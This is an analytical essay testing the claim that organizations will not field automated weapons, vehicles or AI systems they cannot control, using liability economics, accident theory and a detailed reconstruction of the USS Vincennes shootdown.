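# Does self-interest keep automation under control? The historical record of organizations that fielded systems they could not fully control

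## The claim that self-interest keeps automation under control

The self-interest claim is that organizations will not field automated systems they cannot control, because losing control would hurt them. It comes up in debates over autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence, usually as a reason not to worry too much. Proponents argue that no commander wants a weapon that may kill his own troops, and that a product that keeps making mistakes drives away customers, attracts lawsuits and eventually loses money. If the claim is right, regulators have fairly little left to do, because the people with the most to lose are already keeping these systems under control. The claim can be checked against the historical record, since armed forces and companies have fielded automated systems for decades and have lost control of some of them.

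### Control, builders and deployers

A delivery firm might buy vans with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down when the vehicle ahead does. The van maker is the builder, the organization that designs the system, and the delivery firm is the deployer, the organization that puts it to use. The driver's job is supervisory control, in which the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may step in.

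Control is the ability to predict what a system will do in the conditions of use, to notice when it goes wrong, and to correct or stop it in time. Suppose a van's radar follows moving traffic well but tends to miss a parked truck. A driver who doesn't know this cannot predict the failure. A driver who does know may still not notice that the system has missed the truck ahead if the dashboard shows the same green light as always. And a driver who notices with half a second left cannot stop in time, even with working brakes. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, applies the same reasoning to weapons, arguing that operators cannot direct what they cannot observe and understand. The paper also points out that a system can fail without stopping and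 may keep working in a very altered way.

The builder and the deployer of a system usually know different things. The van maker knows about the radar, while the delivery firm knows that its drivers are tired and its streets are full of parked trucks. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a real case. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been identifying cases from treatment that had already begun.

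### The military form

Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the U.S. directive on autonomous weapons. In March 2026 he told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries." He argued that an unreliable weapon is by definition a bad one, and that the commanders and operators whose lives depend on it have strong reasons to make sure it works.

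By Horowitz's count, about forty militaries have fielded weapons with some autonomy since the early 1980s. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that an operator can switch to automatic when more missiles are coming in than a person could handle. This is supervisory control, and the operator can also switch it off. Nobody supervises a radar-hunting missile after launch, so the only way to control it is to predict beforehand what it will hit. Horowitz noted that the radar it finds might be on the roof of a school.

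Horowitz's confidence applies to the United States, and he allowed that there may be other militaries to worry about. Soldiers in the field have procedures and training, and their own lives are at stake, but he doubted that the same incentives reach senior leaders who rely on AI tools for advice. His argument is therefore strongest for people near the weapon, and most of the officials who decide what to buy are not among them.

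Critics of autonomous weapons tend to accept that military leaders want to keep control of them. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, in IEET's *Terminating the Terminator* (2013), objected to letting the Pentagon oversee itself, yet accepted that military leaders do not want a war that humans cannot control. Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, set out seven rules for using such weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), partly to make loss of control less likely. This is decent evidence that senior leaders do want to keep control, though it also suggests that Work thought this motive needed to be backed by written rules.

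Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, concedes in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that militaries are unlikely to knowingly field weapons they cannot control. He thinks they may end up doing so anyway, because a force that reacts at machine speed has an advantage over one that waits for people, and its rivals will feel they have to keep up. When stock markets went through a similar contest, regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no equivalent.

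### The commercial form

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a blunt version of this claim in 2023. When the BBC asked him about AI at or above the human level, he replied, "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it", as 21st Century Chronicle reported. He also often compared the problem to jet engines. In remarks reported by TechSpot, he said nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe because nobody had invented one yet. Engineers eventually made turbojets safe, but when TIME printed a version of the comparison, its editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. The history of jets supports the idea that an industry learns from its losses much better than it supports the idea that companies see the danger first and stop.

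Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, made the commercial version of this claim to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives on October 30, 2019, after two of the company's 737 MAX airliners had crashed, killing 346 people. In response to questions from Representative Tom Malinowski, he confirmed that Boeing had written off billions of dollars. Malinowski then asked whether lobbying for faster certification had been in the company's interest. Muilenburg disagreed with the premise, saying, "Our business model is about safe airplanes." He told another member that no other model was sustainable for Boeing, according to Aerospace America's *Boeing chief plans to stay as lawmakers press for more accountability* (2019).

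He may well have been right about that. Representative Colin Allred, who was criticizing him, made nearly the same point at the same hearing when he called industry capture of safety regulation bad business. But companies can still do things that are bad for them. The claim that a company won't do something because it would hurt the company therefore depends on further assumptions, which people who make the claim rarely spell out.

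Narayanan and Kapoor come closer than most to claiming that self-interest keeps automation under control. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people and organizations staying in charge and a growing share of human work consisting of overseeing machines. They think markets will drive most of this because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." In their account, an organization tries a system on less critical work and gives it more critical work only if it performs well. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

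By control they mean audits, monitoring that calls a person in when something drifts, automatic cut-offs, and designs that let people undo what the machine has done, more than a person approving every action. They think that requiring approval for every action either leads the person to approve things without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. This is a striking concession in an essay that relies on markets to reward safety.

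Narayanan and Kapoor attach several conditions to their optimism:

- People must be able to trace the harm to the product. After a car crash this is fairly easy, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. With social media feeds the research is still contested, and the companies have arguably neglected safety.
- The company must bear the cost. Steamboat operators, mines, meatpackers and garment factories all cut corners on safety for as long as workers and customers paid for it. Those races ended when regulation moved the cost back to the companies.
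- The rewards of getting ahead must not be so large that they override the usual caution.
- The company must not be so big that its failure drags everyone else down, in which case its eventual bankruptcy is little comfort.

The essay excludes military AI because much of it is classified and its dynamics are different, so it is not a source for the claim about armies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that markets reward safety comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, also aggressive, faces lawsuits, and they leave its outcome open. They think safety helped cause the success. That seems plausible, though four companies are a small sample, and a regulator imposed much of Cruise's punishment. More basically,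 Cruise and Uber suffered these consequences only after putting their cars on public roads, which fits the claim that carelessness hurts a company but not the claim that the prospect of harm keeps careless companies off the road.

The two have since defended their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that some of AI's risks are unknown even to the companies that develop it. Their reply deals mostly with misuse by outsiders and recommends, perhaps rightly, that society get better at absorbing harm. But Thompson's point is a problem for the self-interest claim, because a company has no selfish reason to hold back a product whose danger it has not noticed.

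### Strong and weak versions

When people say that self-interest keeps automation under control, they may mean a strong claim or a much weaker one. The strong claim is that self-interest is enough, so organizations left alone will keep their machines under control. The weak claim is that self-interest makes organizations more careful than they would otherwise be, but control also requires laws, liability and outside testing.

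Taken literally, LeCun's remark is the strong version of the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the weak version, though an occasional sentence of theirs sounds stronger. They expect market forces to be adequate in many cases and want safety regulation to fill the gaps. Horowitz relies heavily on the law of war, the Pentagon's testing process and a commander who will have to answer for the result, though his slogan also sounds strong.

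Alan Greenspan, who chaired the U.S. Federal Reserve until 2006, believed the strong version of this claim about banks, trusting them to look after their own survival. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, he told Congress that he had "made a mistake in presuming" that banks' self-interest made them the best protectors of their shareholders, according to a transcript in The Washington Times (2008). Andrews (2008), in *Greenspan Concedes Error on Regulation*, reported that he said he was in a state of "shocked disbelief". Banks differ from automated weapons, and Greenspan limited his admission to some financial products. But he had drawn the same inference about self-interest, with more data on his industry than anyone has on AI.

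### Four questions for each case

The strong version of the claim is roughly that organizations wait to field a system until they can control it. It assumes that losing control would hurt the organization, that the organization can see this in advance, and that the people who decide care more about this harm than about whatever they gain by going ahead. Four questions help identify where this reasoning held or failed in a given case.

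- What did the organization know beforehand? Scharre's concession covers only weapons that a military knows it cannot control. Cut down to that, the claim is probably true and not very reassuring. Most real cases fall somewhere between knowledge and ignorance, with a test result that somebody explained away or an email that went nowhere. It also matters whether the builder or the deployer had the information.
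- What pushed it to go ahead? UNIDIR observes that safety always competes with other aims. A commander might prefer radio silence, to keep an attack secret, over the ability to monitor a weapon and call it off.
- Who bore the loss? It may have fallen on the deployer, on the builder, or on people who had no part in the decision.
- What did the organization change afterward? If it fixed the problem, self-interest at least worked as a teacher. If it carried on as before, even the weak version is in some trouble.

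The main cases are these:

- In 1988 the U.S. Navy cruiser *Vincennes*, which had a highly automated air-defense system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.
- In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, U.S. Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen on their own side.
- In 2018 and 2019 flight control software pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and both crashed.
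- In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour when its own software flooded the market with unintended orders.
- Since 2023 several technology companies have released AI products with control problems that they knew about.

Something went wrong in all of these cases, so they cannot show how often self-interest works. When an army quietly cancels an unreliable weapon, no official inquiry follows. The weak version is a claim about tendencies, so testing it requires accident rates and examples of restraint. A few clear exceptions do count heavily against the strong version, which says that self-interest is enough.

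Some exceptions to the claim are clearer than others, depending mostly on who was harmed. The people killed on the Iranian airliner were civilians from another country, and a defender of the claim can fairly say that self-interest was never expected to protect them. Economists call harm to people other than the decision-makers an externality, and Narayanan and Kapoor already list externalities as an exception. The 737 MAX is a mixed case because passengers and crews died, but Boeing also lost billions. The externality defense mostly fails for the Patriot and Knight Capital. Patriot crews killed men from their own coalition, which the military form of the claim says no commander will risk, and Knight lost its own money. If those organizations had warnings and went ahead, they had a self-interested reason to hold back and it was not enough.

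## Why an organization might field a system it cannot control

Suppose a company could make $10 million by launching an automated system, but a serious failure would cost it $400 million. If the company cares only about its own money, it should hold back when the expected loss, which is the chance of failure multiplied by $400 million, is more than $10 million. That happens when the risk is above 2.5%. If the true risk is 5%, the expected loss is $20 million, so the company should wait.

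The self-interest claim assumes that real organizations do roughly this calculation and get it about right. But fairly small changes to the numbers reverse the answer:

- The company believes the risk is 1%. The expected loss now looks like $4 million, and it launches.
- The company owns only $100 million. It cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $5 million, and it launches even if it knows the true risk.
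- A rival is about to launch a similar system and would take $20 million of the company's existing business. The gain from launching now rises to $30 million, and the company launches.

The company that believes the risk is 1% is mistaken, and better information would stop it from launching. The other two companies have made no mistake. The company with $100 million launches because other people would bear the remaining $300 million. The company with a rival is in a worse position. If both companies launch, neither takes business from the other, so each gains $10 million and carries an expected loss of $20 million. Both would do better if both waited, but self-interest pushes each to launch because launching is better for it whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

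The person who decides may also stand to gain or lose different amounts from the company. Suppose a manager gets a $300,000 bonus at launch and would lose $1 million in future pay if the system failed while she was still in the job. The chance of failure is 5%, and there is an even chance that she would have left by then. Her expected loss is $25,000, so she launches, although shareholders can expect to lose $10 million on the decision.

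Armies count lives and battles more than dollars, and their estimates are looser, but the structure of the decision is the same.

### Liability, insurance and reputation

The best theoretical case for the self-interest claim starts with liability. If a company must pay for all the harm it causes, and has the money to pay, then the best decision for the company is also the best one for society. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) shows formally that people who can cover the harm they might do will take on a risky activity only if its benefits exceed the expected harm, and will take the right amount of care.

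An organization has less reason to be careful when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, and it may also spend too little on making the plant safe. The launch example shows the second effect. Suppose a $3 million test program would cut the risk from 5% to 4%. A company that would bear the full $400 million loss saves $4 million in expected losses, so it should pay for the program. A company with only $100 million to lose saves $1 million, so it skips the program.

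Shavell found that the choice of legal rule matters. The example so far assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would accept the test program as reasonable care, the poorer company will buy it, because spending $3 million frees it from an expected bill of $5 million. Once its assets fall below $60 million, its expected bill is less than the cost of the test, and it no longer has a financial reason to buy it. A negligence rule also lets a careful company launch a product whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, since the company will not have to pay for that harm.

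The same arithmetic applies to externalities. If $300 million of the $400 million loss would fall on bystanders who have no practical way to sue, a selfish company will act as though the loss were $100 million, however rich it is.

Insurance can close some of this gap. A fair premium for the whole $400 million risk would be $20 million, twice what the launch would bring in, so a company that had to buy full cover would not launch. The company with $100 million would rather not buy it, because three quarters of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. This supports making insurance compulsory, but Shavell found that compulsory insurance improves care only when insurers can observe how careful their clients are. When they can't, it makes clients less careful. An insurer can easily check whether a utility has installed a safety device, but judging how well the utility trains its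 operators is much harder.

Insurers also have to care about preventing losses, and they don't always. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, describes a large reinsurance company that discovered it was making more money by moving premiums between currencies than by judging risks well. It hired more traders, cut its property inspectors and signed up riskier properties. The trading profits more than covered the extra claims, but the public lived with more fires and explosions. Perrow calls this the "socialization of risk".

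Reputation may be the strongest part of the case, because losing it can cost a company more than it currently owns. Suppose the company with $100 million also expects to earn $30 million a year from customers who will return as long as they trust it. At a 10% discount rate, those future profits are worth about $300 million. A failure that drove the customers away would therefore cost the company $400 million after all, and it should wait. This argument holds only if the harm is traceable, a condition Narayanan and Kapoor already set, and if customers have somewhere else to go. The company must also expect to be around for years, which a startup running out of cash may not.

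This is a good argument for the weak version of the claim, and it might come close to supporting the strong version in industries where firms are solvent and harm can be traced. It applies poorly to militaries. An army doesn't go bankrupt after a disaster, and a navy with only one supplier for a combat system can't easily switch to another. For militaries, the argument depends mostly on commanders' concern for their own troops and missions.

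### How organizations misjudge the risk

Even a company that would bear the whole loss has to know the risk, and a short record without accidents is very weak evidence that the risk is low. A system that fails 45% of the time will still get through five uses without a failure about once in twenty tries. Five such uses therefore rule out only failure rates above about 45% at 95% confidence (from solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05). A system with a 5% failure rate would get through five uses without a failure 77% of the time. To show that the rate is below the break-even 2.5%, the company would need 119 uses in a row without a failure, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%.

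These figures assume that every use is alike, which makes the record look better than it is, since a peacetime exercise is not much like a war. Insurers have a real advantage because they can combine their clients' experience. An insurer with sixty clients who had each used the same product five times would have the 300 uses, but nobody has that history for a new product.

An accident can also turn out harmless by luck. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the U.S. government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that could have been as deadly. According to Perrow, people were spared because some other condition for disaster was missing, such as a nearby population or the wrong wind. He suspects such luck is one reason people in power keep building these plants.

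The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how organizations come to misread a record like this. She studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after seals in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle came home safely and they found technical reasons to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Each decision looks reasonable in light of the one before, so it can happen without anyone hiding anything or knowingly gambling with lives. *High reliability organizations* (Little 2019), a post by the philosopher Daniel Little, describes something similar before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, when senior NASA managers treated a foam strike during liftoff as another of the many debris strikes they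 had seen before.

Weapons buyers have further reasons to underrate the risk. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article on U.S. weapons buying, lists several. Planners focus on the best case and ignore how similar projects went. People demand stronger proof of bad news than of good news. The U.S. military's "can-do" ethos discourages doubt, and program managers who need funding have reason to oversell. In the Future Combat Systems program, which the Army canceled after spending at least $19 billion, RAND researchers found a belief that managers had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

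Some of the article's examples support the self-interest claim. The US Navy gave up on its electromagnetic rail gun in 2021, after fifteen years and about $500 million, because it couldn't solve problems such as rapid barrel wear. Armed forces evidently do drop weapons that don't work. But testing will probably miss a one-in-a-thousand failure of control, whereas rapid barrel wear shows up in every test.

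Optimism matters more when many organizations face the same choice. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating the risk, the chance that at least one of them does is 41%. One company's mistake is enough to expose the public to a dangerous product, even if the other four are sensible.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

Perrow's own theory is more pessimistic, since he thinks nobody can work out the risk of some systems in advance. He developed it from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, retells that accident because he thinks weapons can fail in the same way. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and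 a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the stuck one.

Perrow counts four failures, any of which the operators could have handled easily if it had happened alone. He argues that two features of a system make such accidents inevitable, though rare. The first is complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't readily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble spreads quickly and leaves little room to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly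 coupled, and Perrow puts military early-warning systems in the same category.

Perrow argues that better management doesn't fully solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires fast, centralized decisions, while complexity requires leaving decisions to the people on the spot, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. He therefore wants society to redesign, shrink or abandon some systems. If he is right, an organization with everything to lose could try hard to control its system and still fail.

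Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). They judged that AI systems were already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products at the time fed one model's output into another. They expected the coupling to tighten.

Perrow's theory covers fewer accidents than people often suppose. He says that none of the famous disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger*, was a normal accident, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. Scharre, by contrast, lists *Challenger* among failures that careful organizations did not anticipate. The disagreement matters for the self-interest claim. If nobody could have foreseen the failure, the organization had no warning to act on. On Perrow's reading, the mistakes were avoidable, so one has to ask why the organization went ahead.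 His answers include pressure to produce more at lower cost, investigators who stop once they have blamed the operators, and losses that fall on the public.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organizations run hazardous technology for years with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on U.S. aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck. According to Little's summary, researchers in this tradition found that such organizations tend to have leaders who put safety first, backups for important functions, constant training, a habit of learning from near misses, and front-line staff with the authority to act on danger. The theory suggests that control depends mostly on good management, so investigators should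 be able to trace an accident to thin training, ignored expertise or leaders with other priorities.

The carriers did become much safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives U.S. Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These raw counts don't show how much of the improvement came from management and how much from better aircraft or less flying. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies looked at units within larger organizations, so excellent performance on a flight deck is weak evidence about the rest of the Navy, and weaker still about its weapons buyers. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt how far the findings apply to complex, high-risk systems. For the self-interest claim, the theory is encouraging about what organizations can do, but it doesn't show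 whether their leaders will choose to put safety first.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the U.S. nuclear weapons system, which should have been an easy case for high reliability, since no organization has a stronger reason to avoid an accident. He examined its accidents and near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Training was often ineffective, and units failed to learn from accidents or learned the wrong lessons. The interests of particular groups, production pressure and what Perrow's summary calls "macho" values took priority over safety. Sagan also argued that backups and safety devices can cause accidents by making a system more complex.

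Perrow is not a neutral source for this verdict. A defender of high reliability could reply that the United States got through the Cold War without an accidental nuclear explosion, even after one of its bombers mistakenly dropped two bombs on North Carolina. Sagan's evidence is still a problem for the self-interest claim, because the organizations involved had about as strong a motive to be careful as possible and still kept having close calls.

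### Flaws that start in development

In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both theories start too late because they mostly examine how a military runs a system after fielding it, while contractors and procurement officials have often made the important safety decisions years before. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that put 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the earliest phase of design.

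The U.S. military has typically bought software through waterfall development. Officials write the requirements, and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Future users give their views near the end. Ding describes three ways this process can lead to accidents.

A confusing interface is one reason an organization might field a system it cannot control. Designers who seldom talk to users build screens and controls that meet the specification but confuse people under stress. Drones have crashed, for instance, because the buttons for different settings looked too much alike.

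An organization may also field a system it cannot control because its builder does not learn how users will run it. In 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a U.S. barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long periods without restarting it. The deployer knew that crews were doing this, but the builder and the deployer did not put the two facts together in time to prevent the deaths.

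In the last path, everybody knows about the hazard. Users report a problem during final testing, when changing the design costs too much. In the launch example, a fix that would have cost $1 million while the design was still on paper might cost $25 million after production starts, more than the $20 million expected loss from leaving the flaw alone. The remaining safe choice is to cancel the system, and by then many people have reasons to resist that. Ding adds that established contractors profit from the waterfall process and that many procurement officials grew up with it.

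Ding finds this pattern behind the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns, among other cases. If he is right, a commander's self-interest takes effect years too late to do much good.

### Military competition

In a 2016 paper, Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous system by how much damage it can do before a person can correct it. With a weapon that waits for human approval, this may be a single bad shot. A fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and every copy with the same flaw might do so at once, a risk he calls mass fratricide.

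A loss that large should make an army more cautious, and Scharre recommends keeping a person involved wherever possible. But war also raises the chance of failure. An enemy hides information, feeds false data to sensors, hacks what it can and exploits any behavior it can predict. Heavy use also makes even rare errors likely. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had sixty Patriot batteries in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so a Pentagon task force put the number of possible encounters between them in the millions. If the chance of a fatal mistake were one in a million per encounter, three million encounters would produce about three fatal mistakes on average.

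In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former U.S. Navy secretary Richard Danzig considers why armies would accept such risks. He accepts that the United States has strong reasons to seek technological superiority, but argues that superiority is not the same as security. A stronger arsenal may deter an enemy, but deterrence "is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents." Rivals soon copy new technology, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety, and their accidents with viruses or AI systems may spread beyond their borders. Danzig expects the American national security establishment to lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways."

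He has little faith in testing or human supervisors. Developers can test self-driving cars on real roads, he told Breaking Defense in *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), but no test can fully reproduce what an enemy will do. And an officer who sees the battle only through the machine's data isn't much of an independent check on it.

Danzig's argument fits the prisoner's dilemma fairly well, and people who believe self-interest keeps automation under control have no easy answer to it. The argument also applies when countries only believe they are rivals. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race, but worried that countries that believed they were in one would cut corners on testing.

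### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations lead to different expectations about what investigators will find in an organization's files, and about what would prevent the next accident.

| Explanation | What the files should contain | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged risk | Low estimates that people sincerely believed, based on few tests | More testing, outside estimates |
| Capped or external loss | Accurate warnings, with most of the harm expected to fall on others | Liability, compulsory insurance |
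| Rivalry | Accurate warnings alongside worries about a competitor's dates | Rules that bind every competitor |
| A manager's own incentives | Warnings that never reached the people who would bear the loss | Pay and promotion that depend on later results |
| Normal accident | No usable warning, and small failures that nobody had connected | Simpler systems with more slack |
| Lapse in reliability | Thin training, experienced staff overruled | Training, more authority for operators |
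| Normalization of deviance | Repeated warnings, each with a reason for accepting it | Fresh reviewers for old exceptions |
| Waterfall development | User complaints that came too late to change the design | Trials with users from the start |

Most real accidents will match several rows, so Ding looks for evidence that fits only one theory. A known flaw that made the system no more complex, and that better training could not have fixed, would favor his account over both Perrow's and the high-reliability school's. This method is sensible but needs a comparison group. If nearly all military software, including the software that worked, came out of a waterfall process, then finding that process behind an accident is little evidence that the process caused it. Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigations, where investigators find conditions A and B at the site and blame them,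 but nobody visits the plants that had A and B and no accident.

Who writes a report also affects what is in it. Ding notes that military boards of inquiry usually consist of operators who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials, so a report that blames only the crew is weak evidence that the builder did nothing wrong. Documents from before the accident are much better evidence, because the people who wrote them did not know how things would turn out. A dated test report that names the person who received it can show whether an organization knew about a problem and went ahead anyway.

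## Navy investigations of the Vincennes and later accidents

The computers on the USS *Vincennes* recorded what its radar detected and many of the buttons its crew pressed, so investigators could compare what people remembered about July 3, 1988 with the data the ship had at the time. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and the comments of the commanders who reviewed them. The report is excellent evidence about the last seven minutes of the flight, but much weaker evidence about the years in which the Navy and its contractor designed the ship's combat system.

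### What Aegis automates

Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes*, uses a long-range radar to follow many aircraft and missiles at once. Its computers give each contact a common track number for everyone to use and share tracking information with other ships over a data link. They also help sort contacts into threats and non-threats and match weapons to targets. The system can track and fire at a target almost automatically, but on July 3 the ship could not fire a missile until the captain turned a key.

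Aegis could not tell what kind of aircraft it was tracking. The radar operators could not judge a contact's size, so a large airliner and a small fighter looked much the same to them. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that identifying the type of aircraft still required human judgment.

### The shootdown

In 1988 the U.S. Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the *Vincennes*. The cruiser and a frigate, the *Elmer Montgomery*, went after the boats and opened fire at 6:43 Greenwich time. The *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters during the fight. Fogarty's timeline then runs as follows:

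- **6:47.** Iran Air Flight 655 takes off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners share with fighters, and the ship's radar detects it 47 nautical miles away. The flight is 27 minutes late. A sailor checks the timetable and doesn't find it, partly because the room is dark and Dubai is in another time zone, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.
- **6:50.** An operator sees an electronic reply that the crew associates with Iranian F-14 fighters and reports a possible F-14. A round jams in the forward gun. The ship turns hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fall off the consoles.
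- **6:51.** The officer in charge of air defense tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching and that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away. Another officer jumps up and says "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge this.
- **6:52.** The plane comes within 20 miles, but Rogers holds fire because the ship has not picked up any signals from a fighter's radar. Nobody answers the ship's radio warnings.
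- **6:53.** The plane climbs past 11,000 feet. Toward the end of this minute, Rogers starts to hear that it is descending.
- **6:54.** Rogers turns the key five seconds into the minute. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship, and kill all 290 people aboard.

Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds and had spent most of that time concentrating on the gunboats.

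The F-14 report was the first serious mistake. Warships send out a signal asking aircraft to identify themselves, and the airliner answered with a civilian code for the whole flight. The operator had set his equipment to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. To follow the plane as it flew away, he had to move that setting by hand, but he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the operator had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, partly because the weather carried radio signals unusually far.

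The reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. Crowe thought it made little difference, because Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft much the same way. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, wrote that from that moment the air-defense team was convinced it was facing an F-14. Crist's view seems better supported, since later warnings addressed the plane as an "Iranian fighter" and the team interpreted everything else about it on that assumption.

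### Why the crew reported a descent

The evidence that Aegis had the altitude right is very strong. The ship's radar and the airliner's transponder both recorded a steady climb, and sailors on the USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, also saw the plane climbing. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. But the petty officer passing aircraft information to the captain reported a descent, and three others on watch also believed the plane was descending, though perhaps not independently.

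Fogarty's official explanation was stress. He consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure that an attack is under way may unconsciously reject or distort information that doesn't fit. The petty officer was agitated, and witnesses said he was yelling by the end. But the two experts reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed, and their theory could explain almost any mistake by a frightened person. Ding reports in *Machine Failing* that later studies gave more weight to information overload and awkward displays.

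The displays made a mistake harder to catch. The captain and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens that showed each aircraft's position and heading, but not its altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout at each console, with nothing to show whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to remember an earlier number and compare the two. An arrow showing the direction of change would have helped anyone who looked at the readout, but the air-defense officer didn't check the one directly in front of him, so the missing arrow explains only part of what happened.

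Fogarty also raised a simpler possibility, that someone confused altitude with distance. The petty officer may have misread his own screen, or he may have called out distances that others took for altitudes. The details fit this quite well. According to Crist, the crew heard that the plane was losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is what a listener would conclude if he took "eleven, ten, nine" to mean thousands of feet when it meant miles. The petty officer also remembered the plane being at 10,000 feet and 10 miles away when the missiles left, but it was above 12,000 feet.

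The remaining explanation is a mix-up over track numbers. The *Vincennes* first labeled the airliner 4474, while the *Sides* labeled it 4131. The computers matched the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Captain Kristen Dotterway, whose reconstruction Ding describes, argued that crew members who asked about 4474 received information about this other aircraft, which was landing on a U.S. carrier.

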